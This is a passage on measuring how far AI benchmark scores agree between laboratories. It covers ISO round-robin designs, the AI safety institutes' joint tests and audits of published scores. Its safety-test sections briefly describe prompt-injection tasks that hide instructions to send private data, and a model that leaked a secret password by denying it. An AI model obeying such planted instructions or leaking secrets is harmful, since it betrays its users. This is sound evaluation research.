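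### Crossing data sets with analyses

In a crossed design, researchers apply every analysis to every data set, so they can compare the two sources of disagreement directly. Pauw, Kästner and Thünemann (2017), in *Nanoparticle Size Distribution Quantification*, used this design to study small-angle X-ray scattering, which estimates the sizes of tiny particles from how they scatter X-rays. They collected 45 measurements of the same silver particles from 22 laboratories and analysed each measurement with the same three methods.

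The instruments and the methods both made little difference to the measured radius. One method gave a volume-weighted average radius of 3.22 ± 0.04 nanometres across the data sets, and another gave 3.18. The difference between methods was statistically significant but only about 1%.

In that study, the same team ran all three methods with standard procedures. For *The human factor* (2023), Pauw, Smales and colleagues then sent four data sets to other researchers and received 46 sets of answers. For two easy samples, half of the answers were within 1.5% for average particle size and within 40% for the width of the size distribution. In the earlier study, the standard deviations across laboratories were about 1% for the average and 10% for the width. These measures of spread are not quite the same, but differences between analysts seem to have affected the width much more than the average.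 For two harder samples, both powders, the 2023 figures rose to 44% for the average and 86% for the width.

Those figures would have been much worse if the organisers had not corrected the answers. On the answer sheet, they had asked for "size", deliberately without specifying radius or diameter. About 72% of the participants gave the radius, so the organisers doubled those values. AI laboratories that exchange results could have a similar problem with "accuracy", because some may count failed requests as wrong answers and others may not.

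Pan, Ren and colleagues (2022) reported a larger crossed experiment in *Assessing reproducibility of inherited variants detected with short-read whole genome sequencing*. Six laboratories sequenced eight DNA samples, with three repeats of each. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments. A program called an aligner then finds where each fragment belongs in the genome, and a caller identifies where the person's DNA differs from a reference. Pan and colleagues tested 56 combinations of aligners and callers and measured how well the repeats of each sample agreed.

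The choice of caller had the largest effect, followed by the aligner. In one statistical model, callers accounted for more than 60% of the contributions. The sequencing platform, which in this analysis included the laboratory and the kit used to prepare the DNA, came third. The choice of DNA sample had little effect. *A Distributed Whole Genome Sequencing Benchmark Study*, which compared several sequencing centres, also reports that the most significant differences came from analysis pipelines.

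When Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment, the platform's share was larger. They suggest this was because they used two preparation kits instead of one. The result of a crossed experiment therefore depends on how varied its equipment and software are. An AI round robin that used three identical servers would find almost no hardware effect, even if other servers would have given very different scores.

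### Nested designs

A laboratory can also vary its own conditions and measure how much each one matters. ISO's nested designs are for this. They divide the laboratory effect B into smaller effects:

y = m + B₀ + B₁ + B₂ + … + e

B₁ and B₂ are the effects of factors that each laboratory deliberately varies, such as the operator or the calibration. B₀ is the rest of the laboratory effect. Intermediate precision is the spread of results when some of these factors vary within one laboratory. ISO mentions a study of copper ore by 35 laboratories, in which measurements made at different times had a standard deviation 1.5 times that of measurements made under repeatability conditions.

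In a fully nested design, a laboratory might have two operators who each perform their own two calibrations. In a partially nested design, some factors within a laboratory are crossed, as when two operators both use the same two instruments. An AI laboratory could similarly run the same two inference engines on each of two machines to separate the effect of the engine from that of the machine.

The number of runs grows quickly. With two options for each of three factors and two runs of every combination, each laboratory needs 2³ × 2 = 16 runs. A second scoring program requires no new runs because it can score the saved outputs.

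ISO also includes orthogonal arrays, which use only some of the combinations. If each laboratory compares its own settings, serving software and hardware with a shared version of each, four combinations are enough:

| Combination | Run settings | Serving software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | Own | Own |
| 2 | Own | Shared | Shared |
| 3 | Shared | Own | Shared |
| 4 | Shared | Shared | Own |

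To find the effect of run settings, the laboratory compares the average of combinations 1 and 2 with that of 3 and 4. Each average includes one result from the laboratory's own serving software and one from the shared version, and the same is true of the hardware, so those effects cancel out. The drawback of running fewer combinations is that if a particular prompt works badly with a particular engine, the problem will look like a hardware effect.

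### Exchanging saved outputs

For an AI benchmark, the raw data are the model's outputs. Each laboratory can run the benchmark in its usual way and send the outputs to the others, which score them with their own programs. Government AI safety institutes have exchanged logs in one of their joint tests.

Software engineering researchers have studied scoring separately. *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation* (2021) applies ISO's nested model to 74 programs written for earlier experiments, scoring them with different sets of tests. The repeatability standard deviation was zero because repeating the same tests gave identical results, but changing the tests gave a standard deviation of 31.1 in the quality score. A scoring method can therefore be perfectly repeatable and still give results that differ greatly from another's.

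Suppose that three AI laboratories exchange their outputs and get these invented scores:

| Outputs from | Program A | Program B | Program C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 90 | 95 | 96 | 93.7 |
| Laboratory B | 91 | 96 | 97 | 94.7 |
| Laboratory C | 89 | 94 | 95 | 92.7 |
| **Mean** | 90 | 95 | 96 | 93.7 |

In an ordinary round robin, each laboratory would score only its own outputs, and the results would be 90, 96 and 95. Those results would not show why laboratory A was six points below laboratory B. In the exchange, program B gives laboratory A's outputs 95, so scoring explains five of the six points and the outputs explain the other one.

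The column means differ from the overall mean by −3.7, 1.3 and 2.3 points, which gives a variance of 10.3. The row means differ from it by 0, 1 and −1 points, which gives a variance of 1.0. Scoring therefore accounts for about 91% of the sum of the two variances.

The differences between rows could easily be chance. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which is more than the one-point difference here. Each laboratory would have to submit several runs to show that its outputs were really better or worse. The differences between columns don't have this problem, because all three programs score the same outputs. But if a language model does the grading, it may grade the same output differently the second time, so the laboratories should repeat the grading too.

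Without program A, the variance of the column means would be only 0.5, and the outputs would account for more of the variance than the scoring. Reporting that program A gives scores five points lower than program B is therefore more useful than reporting only that scoring caused 91% of the variance. ISO makes a related distinction between fixed effects, where the particular programs are of interest, and random effects, where they stand for a larger population. Three programs are a very small sample of all the harnesses in use.

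For this to work, the laboratories have to save each output, the reason it stopped, and a record of failed requests. With agents, they may also need to save the final state of the sandbox.

### Interactions and missing answers

In the table above, changing the program has the same effect on every laboratory's outputs, but this won't always be true. Suppose laboratory A prompts the model to write "Answer: C", laboratory B prompts it to put the letter in a box, and each laboratory's parser often misses the other format. Each program might then score its own laboratory's outputs at 95% and the other's at 75%.

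All the row and column means would then be 85%, so the variance of each set of means would be zero, even though changing the program moves a score by 20 points. The laboratories' original scores agree at 95%, and the disagreement appears only when they exchange outputs. This is an interaction: the effect of the program depends on which outputs it scores. An analyst can find interactions by subtracting the row mean and column mean from each score and adding the overall mean. The result is 10 or −10 in this example and zero everywhere in the three-by-three table.

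Token limits cause another difficulty, because rescoring can't restore an answer that the model never finished. Suppose that laboratory A's limit cuts off 10 of 100 outputs. Program A counts unfinished answers as wrong, while program B leaves them out of the average:

| Outputs from | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A (90 complete, 81 correct) | 81% | 90% |
| Laboratory B (100 complete, 90 correct) | 90% | 90% |

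Laboratory A would report 81% and laboratory B would report 90%. Laboratory A could close this gap by switching to program B. It could also close it by keeping program A and raising its token limit, if the model then answered nine of the ten unfinished questions correctly. Since either change alone is enough, there is no single correct figure for the share of the gap that scoring caused.

Still, the two changes are not equally good, because leaving out unfinished answers assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. That assumption may be wrong, since harder questions may need longer answers. To find out, laboratory A has to run the model again with a higher limit.

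### One frozen container on every machine

Exchanging outputs separates scoring from everything before it, but differences between the outputs can still come from run settings, serving software or hardware. If the model's weights are public, a coordinator can freeze the weights, inference engine, prompts and settings in one container. Each laboratory runs the container several times on its own machines, and the coordinator scores all the outputs with one program. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with their kits and single analyst.

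The coordinator can then use ISO's formulas to calculate the between-laboratory variance. With the settings and most of the software fixed, any real differences should come from the hardware or from software outside the container, such as accelerator drivers. If the laboratories disagreed in an ordinary round robin but agree when they use the container, hardware was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, at least for those machines.

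The laboratories can also run each laboratory's usual software on one shared machine. In a fully crossed design, every laboratory's container runs on every laboratory's machine. With three laboratories and three repeats, that takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 runs for each model. If the containers give different results, the laboratories can swap only the inference engines to find out whether the engine or the run settings are responsible.

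A container built for one manufacturer's accelerators often won't run on another's without changes to the engine. Comparing manufacturers this way therefore changes some of the software along with the hardware, so the comparison again can't separate their effects. In agent evaluations, the sandbox should also have a fixed allowance of processors and memory, unless the purpose is to test how that allowance affects results.

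Outsiders can't do any of this if only the developer can run the model. If several laboratories get the same score from the developer's service, they still don't know whether the model would score differently on other accelerators. The developer would have to run that experiment.

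## What did the AI safety institutes find in their joint tests?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. In November 2024, a group of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the US, the UK, Singapore and the European Union. Members have published three joint tests: a small pilot in 2024 and two larger exercises in 2025. The pilot is the closest to a round robin, because it gives several institutes' scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

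### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model with public weights. They used three benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems; SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer; and MMMLU, a knowledge test in 14 languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

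Technical staff met every week, and each team recorded its settings, such as the temperature and the limit on output length. The teams used two evaluation platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, partly to learn how to make such tools work together. The Network did not publish which institute used which platform, or where each hosted the model.

Only the US institute ran MMMLU, so those results can't be compared between laboratories. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, and members suggested adding examples in the other languages next time.

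On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples with written-out reasoning. The US and Singapore used the same eight. Even so, Singapore's score was well below the other two:

| Institute | First score (%) | Score after debugging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 |

The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and debugged the code. They concluded that differences in output parsing and token limits had caused the gap. The Network lists a correction only for Singapore, whose score rose by 6.3 percentage points. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so the correction meant that about 83 more answers were marked correct.

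### A 93% fall in variance

The Network did not calculate variances, but they can be calculated from the scores. Before the correction, the three scores had a mean of 93.7 and a variance of 11.5. After it, the mean was 95.8 and the variance was 0.76. Correcting the parsing and the token limits therefore removed 93% of the variance between the institutes.

This figure is weak evidence that the analysis pipeline causes most disagreement, because it depends on one institute's score changing. The drop also looks larger in variance, which squares the differences, than in standard deviation, which fell 74%, from 3.4 to 0.9 points. With only three laboratories, the 95% confidence intervals for the standard deviation are wide, at roughly 1.8 to 21 points before the correction and 0.5 to 5.5 points after it. These overlap, so the pilot can't establish how much such corrections would reduce disagreement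 among laboratories in general.

It is also unclear how much of the 93% came from scoring, because the Network published only the result of correcting the parsing and the token limits together. Singapore could have separated the two by applying the corrected parser to its original outputs before running the model again with the new limit. Any of the 83 questions recovered by the parser alone would have been scoring errors, and the rest would have been due to the token limit. Verma's GSM8K experiment suggests that a token limit alone could have accounted for all 83.

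The institutes also made the correction after they had seen the scores. People who look for errors because their results disagree have little reason to keep looking once the results agree. If the US parser had accepted 20 wrong answers, for example, its score would still have looked normal, so nobody would have had a particular reason to check. The Network later discussed pre-registration (publishing the method before running the test) and shared ways of reporting negative results. Pre-registration would make it harder to adjust the method until the scores match, though it would not prevent bugs.

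None of these tests isolated the effect of hardware. The Network lists "cloud hosting or hardware decisions" and quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory) among the choices that may affect results, but the institutes did not plan to hold these fixed or vary them. The pilot gives at most a rough limit on the effects of hosting and hardware. With parsing and token limits aligned, no two institutes' scores differed by more than 1.6 points, so any such effects were either small or offset by something else.

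Even that limit may not apply to other benchmarks. The Network acknowledged that GSM8K was probably saturated, meaning models already answered nearly all of it correctly. A small change in the arithmetic can alter a score only on questions where the model is borderline between right and wrong, and an easy benchmark has few of those.

Parsing and token limits are a good explanation for this one disagreement. The institutes found specific faults in code and transcripts, and fixing them brought Singapore's score to within 0.2 points of the US score. This diagnosis is more convincing than the 93% figure.

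### The gap between the US and the UK

The US score remained 1.6 points above the UK score, a difference that seems borderline statistically significant. The published error bars match the binomial standard errors for 1,319 questions, and combining them gives a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference, about half the gap.

But the institutes used the same questions, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. The scores imply that the US run got about 48 questions wrong and the UK run about 69. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of those errors were on the same questions, which the Network did not publish. The possibilities are:

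| Errors in common | Questions that only one institute's run got right | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117 | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 69 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 48 | 21 | 0.35 | 4.6 |

Two runs of the same model should have trouble with many of the same questions, so the first row is unlikely. The gap is therefore probably more than chance. Repeat runs would be a better test, but the pilot's published results contain none.

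The worked examples may have caused the difference. The US and Singapore used the same ones and scored 0.2 points apart, while the UK, which did not use them, scored at least 1.4 points below both. But the UK may also have differed in its platform, its hosting or something else. Running the UK's set-up with the US examples would have been a simple way to check.

### Different prompts on SQuAD 2.0

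On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the choice mattered. The measure was the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning before answering | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

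The variance of these SQuAD 2.0 scores is 22.2, almost twice the variance on GSM8K before debugging, but the two figures reflect different kinds of disagreement. The institutes meant to measure the same thing on GSM8K and found faults, whereas they chose different run settings on SQuAD 2.0, where all three scores could be correct for their own prompts.

Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's. If the reference is "Norman Conquest" and the model answers "successful Norman Conquest of England", recall is 100% and precision is 40%, which gives an F1 score of 57%. A prompt that asks for the shortest possible answer can therefore raise the score without improving the model's understanding of the text. The US team spent extra time optimising its prompt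 for this benchmark, so some of its lead may have come from giving answers in a form that scores better.

The comparison can't show which part of a prompt mattered. Scores were 9.4 points higher with the US prompt than with the UK prompt, but the two differed in both reasoning and instructions. Scores were 4.2 points higher than the UK's with Singapore's prompt, which included four worked examples. Each institute also ran only its own prompt in the published comparison, so any effect of its hosting or scoring can't be separated from the prompt's effect. If all three institutes had run all three prompts, the nine scores would have been enough to look for differences between prompts and between institutes.

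The Network's members reported results for a range of prompts and discussed the trade-offs between them, rather than trying to choose one correct score.

### The multilingual tests

The second exercise, which ran until February 2025, tested safety in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The Singapore institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts in each language. Some prompts were requests for help with crimes or for private information, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language then checked its judgements.

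In this exercise, Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings as Singapore but a slightly different inference environment, to see whether serving software or hardware changed the results. However, Vij and colleagues do not compare the scores from the different environments. Japan's part of the publication includes some results from automated grading, but no matching results from Singapore's run.

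The institutes did not publish the difference between inference environments, and it would have been hard to interpret because an environment combines serving software with hardware. They also did not publish a figure for repeatability. They ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and called the results "sufficiently consistent". Without a standard deviation, readers cannot judge whether a difference of, say, two points between environments would be unusual.

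### Automated and human graders

The multilingual exercise has much more to say about scoring, because the automated judge and the human annotators marked the same saved responses. They disagreed on more than 5% of the labels in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
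| Korean | 6.7% |

The most common reason was that a model began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these responses because of the warning. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could confirm that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge decided that the secret was safe. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the beginning of the response.

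A disagreement rate doesn't tell you how much the final score would change, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Japan published enough detail to calculate the change for 400 responses from each model:

| | Acceptable according to the judge | Acceptable according to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 359 | 319 |
| Model 2 | 389 | 370 |

The judge's only errors here were accepting responses that the humans rejected. Replacing the judge with humans lowers Model 1's score by 10 points and Model 2's by about 5, which widens the gap between the models from 7.5 to 12.8 points. Two laboratories with identical outputs could therefore disagree on how safe each model is and on how much safer one is than the other.

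How often graders agree also depends on what they have to decide. France's annotators disagreed with the judge about whether a response was acceptable in 3% of cases, and about whether it was a refusal in 8% of cases on two of the benchmarks.

Human grading is also an imperfect reference. The Japanese annotators could see which model had produced each response and how the judge had marked it, which may have influenced them. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. French and English annotators marked similar answers differently because they disagreed about whether the details were specific enough to be useful to a criminal.

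Each institute annotated the languages it had expertise in, so the results for different languages also came from different annotators. The 18.9% rate for Japanese might be due to the judge understanding Japanese poorly, or to the Japanese annotators being stricter. To separate these explanations, several institutes would have to grade the same set of responses, perhaps in English.

The exercise also included a cybersecurity strand that tested Mistral Large. The UK ran the two benchmarks, and other members helped analyse the logs. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the UK collected 800 samples on one benchmark and 130,000 on the other. Members agreed on the prompts beforehand and used one platform, Inspect, which saved much of the time they had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

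Having one institute produce all the outputs is a sensible way to share work, but it leaves no way to calculate the variance between laboratories. A fault in that institute's set-up would also affect everyone's conclusions.

### Agents that leak information or commit fraud

The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents. It had two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

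For the first strand, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as an email program, and some tasks contained hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. Two other models and human annotators then judged the full record of what each agent did.

One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. These rates are higher than in the multilingual exercise, perhaps because an agent's actions are harder to assess than a single reply. In one task, an agent started to carry out a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. The humans failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it never finished. Another possible reason for the higher rates is that the organisers kept the judges' marks off the main annotation sheet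 this time, so the humans had less opportunity to copy them. The models, tasks and mix of languages differed too, so the increase has no single explanation.

The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. In Farsi, when one of the judges disagreed with the humans about fraud, it was usually too lenient, but on sensitive information it was too strict in slightly more than half of the disagreements. Such errors can partly cancel in a total score, so a laboratory that looked only at that score could underestimate how often its judge was wrong.

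France and Korea ran their own variations. France rewrote the judge's prompt, which had asked the judge to identify each task's type even though the organisers already knew it. France tested the new prompt on a different model, so its results can't be compared directly with Singapore's. Korea ran one of the main models at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with five repeats at each, and found that temperature had no significant effect on safety.

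Canada's and France's contributors shared the same results, but the publication includes a different overall pass rate from each for the larger model in English, 57.1% from Canada and 60% from France. Seah and colleagues do not explain the difference. The contributors may have treated unmarkable tasks differently, since 89 passes would be 57.1% of all 156 tasks but 60.1% of 148 tasks if eight were left out. It could also be a simple mistake.

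### The cybersecurity agents

The cybersecurity strand came closer to a round robin, because three members ran agents: the UK institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The three members used two open models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier tasks).

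The three members first ran baseline tests to check that their set-ups were consistent. The baseline used a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Bash commands and Python programs. Each member then varied different parameters, which together covered temperature, token limits, prompts and tools.

This division of labour makes it hard to separate the effect of a parameter from the effect of the laboratory that tested it. If one member ran all the high-temperature tests on a less reliable machine, the machine's failures would look like an effect of temperature. The same problem arises when each operator uses only their own instrument.

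Seah and colleagues analysed the results with HiBayES, a statistical framework from the UK institute. Their best-fitting model was a hierarchical beta-binomial model. As in the *Listeria* example, the beta-binomial part allows the chance of success to vary. "Hierarchical" means that the analysis groups tasks within benchmarks and lets the estimates for the two AI models inform each other. On a transformed scale, the structure is roughly:

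success rate = benchmark + task + model + token limit + tools + prompt + temperature + (model × temperature)

The last term allows temperature to affect the two models differently. The analysis has no term for the laboratory, and the main results are given by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute, so the exercise doesn't estimate how much the three members disagreed. If all three ran the same baseline, analysts may be able to estimate this from those runs by adding a laboratory term, although with three laboratories the estimate would again be very uncertain.

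### Which settings mattered

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on success. Neither changing the prompt nor removing one tool had a significant effect in the hierarchical analysis. When the organisers took away the Python tool, the agents ran Python from the command line instead. This used many more tokens, but the agents still solved most of the same tasks.

Scores differed between prompts, although the exercise found no significant effect. On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% with the baseline prompt to about 62% with either alternative. Two laboratories using different prompts could easily report a five-point difference, and the exercise had too few runs to rule out the prompt as the cause.

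Temperature affected only Model E. When the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, its average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, even though it tried a much wider variety of commands. The list of key findings swaps the two models, but the detailed analysis consistently identifies E as the sensitive one. Model F had extra sampling limits that restricted it to the most likely tokens, which may be why the higher temperature did not affect it. A laboratory that matched another's temperature but not these limits could still get a different result.

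Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly improved Model E's success rate on Cybench, even though the model had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. It was mostly repeating itself. In the pilot, by contrast, token limits were one of the two causes of a 6.3-point error. Whether a limit matters therefore depends on whether it stops a model that would otherwise have finished.

Seah and colleagues also used the saved runs to estimate the effect of lower token limits. They counted a run as a success only if the agent had solved the task before reaching the lower limit. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. Both models gained little from going beyond 1 million tokens. On Intercode, Model F's success rate was already over 50% at 125,000 tokens. Laboratories with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens would therefore get similar scores,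 but a much lower limit would lower the score.

Repeated runs show that agents' scores can be unstable on a small benchmark. Over ten attempts, Model E had mixed results on 49% of the Intercode tasks, and Model F on 57%. The largest standard deviations that Seah and colleagues report for Intercode success rates are 4.5 points for Model E and 5.5 points for Model F, both from tests with alternative prompts. Multiplying these by 2.8 gives repeatability limits of about 13 and 15 points between two single runs. If each laboratory averaged ten runs, the limits would fall to about 4 and 5 points. Without such repetition, laboratories comparing Intercode results could miss a difference as large as the one in the pilot.

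### Faults in the environment

Some of the agents' failures may have been due more to technical problems than to a lack of ability. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode logs for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", which suggest a problem with the virtual machine the agent worked in. They found these phrases in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

In one task, the agent had to download a file, but its machine couldn't find the website, and both models failed all ten attempts. The researchers opened the same file in an ordinary browser. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

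The wrong file name is an error in the benchmark, and internet access from the sandbox is normally a run setting that the laboratory chooses, so neither is a hardware fault in the usual sense. The file name error would affect every laboratory that used that version of the benchmark. If one laboratory allowed internet access and another blocked it, they would get different scores even on identical machines.

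The figures of 40% and 13% do not measure how many failures the environment caused, because an agent can encounter an error and still have another way to solve the task, and a keyword search can find harmless errors. The rates also depend on the model, since an agent encounters the download error only if it tries to download a file.

If the search found all the relevant cases, the results give a rough upper limit on the effect of environment faults. With the baseline prompt, Model E solved about 68% of Intercode and Model F about 57%. If every failure with signs of a fault had been a success, the scores would have been about 72% and 74%, putting Model F ahead. That assumption is extreme, but the possible effect is large enough that laboratories comparing agents should check their environments before looking for subtler causes.

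### Since the agent tests

The Network changed its name after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The 2026 versions of the multilingual and agent reports describe tests that members completed in 2025. The Singapore institute had already published the multilingual report in June 2025, and the Network published results from the agent tests that July.

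Members met again in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the new guidance on comparing evaluations, some shorter papers by individual members, and plans for further guidance on agents. It does not announce another joint test. The guidance covers many of the problems from the earlier exercises, including scoring criteria, inference settings, logs and debugging. A second exercise like the pilot, with more institutes and repeat runs, would show whether following the guidance brings laboratories' scores closer together.

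### Repeating human evaluations

Researchers in natural language processing have been repeating one another's work for longer, but mainly studies that use human ratings. In the ReproNLP shared tasks, which grew out of a series called ReproGen, teams repeat earlier studies in which people rated a system's output, and the organisers compare the new ratings with the original ones.

The comparisons use a method called quantified reproducibility assessment, which Belz, Popović and Mille (2022) describe in *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results*. It takes its definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, and expresses the spread of a set of scores as a coefficient of variation:

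CV = 100 × standard deviation / mean

The method also corrects for the small number of scores. It expresses the result as a percentage of the mean, so researchers can compare studies that used different scales, such as a five-point rating and a score out of 100.

Without the correction, the coefficient of variation is 3.6% for the institutes' first GSM8K scores and 0.9% for their final scores. The correction would raise both in the same proportion. If calculated from error rates instead of accuracy, the figures would be 54% and 21%, because the standard deviations would be the same but the means much smaller. So when models have nearly solved a benchmark, a low coefficient of variation in accuracy can hide a large relative disagreement about how often a model fails.

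ReproNLP also shows how difficult it can be to start such a comparison. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for published human evaluations that several laboratories could repeat. Only 13% of the papers were practical to repeat and had enough information available, even after the researchers had contacted the authors. All but one of the experiments they selected turned out to have flaws that made an exact repetition of doubtful value. They decided to standardise each experiment first and have two laboratories run the new version. Both would have the same complete instructions, so missing details in the original paper could not explain a difference between their results.

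## How often do separately published scores disagree?

Joint tests are rare, but many organisations publish scores for the same models without coordinating. The shared database EveryEvalEver held more than 200,000 such results by May 2026 (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*). In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined results from this database with descriptions of the benchmarks and checked how well the scores agreed. Their June 2026 audit covers about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

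The audit includes 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and only one party reported scores for 98.2% of them, so readers usually can't use the database to check a published result against another party's. Other scores may exist, since the database depends on what contributors add.

### Two rates of disagreement

Reuel and colleagues flag a disagreement when two parties' scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's scale. For accuracy, that is five percentage points. They give two very different rates of disagreement, 7.2% and 51.9%, because they divide by different totals:

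| What they count | Total | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-benchmark pairs with several reporters | About 900 | About 65 | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores from several organisations on the same metric | 181 | 94 | 51.9% |

A pair counts toward the 900 if two parties report any result for that model on that benchmark, even if they use different metrics. Scores on different metrics can't be compared, so such a pair counts as having no disagreement. The 181 groups include only comparable scores and cover at most 181 pairs, so at least about four fifths of the 900 pairs had no comparable scores. If the 65 flagged pairs are all among those with comparable scores, at least about 36% of the comparable pairs disagreed.

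Metrics can fail to match for trivial reasons. Stanford's HELM harness calls its metric for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro "COT correct" (COT stands for chain of thought), and Reuel and colleagues keep this separate from ordinary accuracy. HELM's score of 71.3% for GPT-4o is therefore not matched with another organisation's "accuracy" score on the same benchmark.

The 51.9% figure is the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small and unusual sample. The project's live site, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, has since grown to 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark, split and metric, and reports 21% disagreement between parties. New data or changes in how the site groups results could explain the fall. Either way, 51.9% is not a stable property of AI benchmarks.

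### Which scores get a second reporter

Evaluations concentrate on popular models and benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. Nineteen organisations reported results for GPT-5. At least two organisations reported MMLU-Pro scores for 166 models, which make up nearly a fifth of all model-benchmark pairs with several reporters. Only six of those models have a flagged disagreement. Agent benchmarks have the most complicated set-ups, and developers are more often the only source of scores for them (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

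This selection could bias the rate in either direction. People may rerun a benchmark because a score looks suspicious, which would make disagreements too common in the sample. But a second listing may be a copy of the first score, which would look like perfect agreement between two laboratories. Reuel and colleagues describe one source, LLM Stats, as a leaderboard aggregator, and Epoch AI's website lists some developer-reported scores alongside its own runs.

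Some apparent disagreements may come from matching the wrong results. Reuel and colleagues use software to recognise different names for the same model, metric or benchmark. In a random sample of its decisions, the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Its mistakes can create false disagreements by merging two benchmarks, or hide real ones by splitting one benchmark in two.

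The largest gap they mention on MMLU-Pro is for "Llama 3.2", which scored 20.9% in Hugging Face's results and 61.8% in Arcadia Impact's. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

Even a correctly matched name can refer to two calculations. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is:

perplexity = exp(L / N)

Perplexity is calculated from a model's total prediction loss on a text divided by the text's length. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity for Llama-2-7B of 5.47 if length is measured in tokens and 8.79 if it is measured in words. The total loss is the same in both cases, so the difference is entirely due to scoring.

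### A fixed threshold ignores chance

The five-point threshold is the same for every benchmark, however noisy its scores are. On GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI saw scores vary by about six points even when it kept the implementation the same. Agents' scores on small sets of tasks can vary more. In some of the 94 flagged groups, the laboratories may therefore agree if they average more runs.

The threshold also misses real differences on larger benchmarks. In the safety institutes' pilot, the original 6.5-point spread on GSM8K exceeded it, but the 1.6-point gap that remained after debugging did not, although that gap was probably more than chance. A better test would compare each gap with how much the scores vary across repeated runs, but most published results don't include them.

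### Why the cause is usually missing

Reuel and colleagues also checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to rerun it. For most benchmarks, they required only the temperature and the token limit, but 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required setting. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, they also looked for an evaluation plan and limits on the run, and found neither for any result.

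For 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. These figures may exaggerate how little developers disclose, because someone copying a score from a paper into the database may leave out settings that the paper gives elsewhere.

The live site now uses a different check, described in EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*. It has eight items, including the harness and its version, and 78% of combinations are missing at least one that applies. Some items are easier to satisfy than they were in the audit. For example, a result can pass the item on sampling settings without giving its temperature. The 78% figure therefore doesn't show that reporting has improved since the audit.

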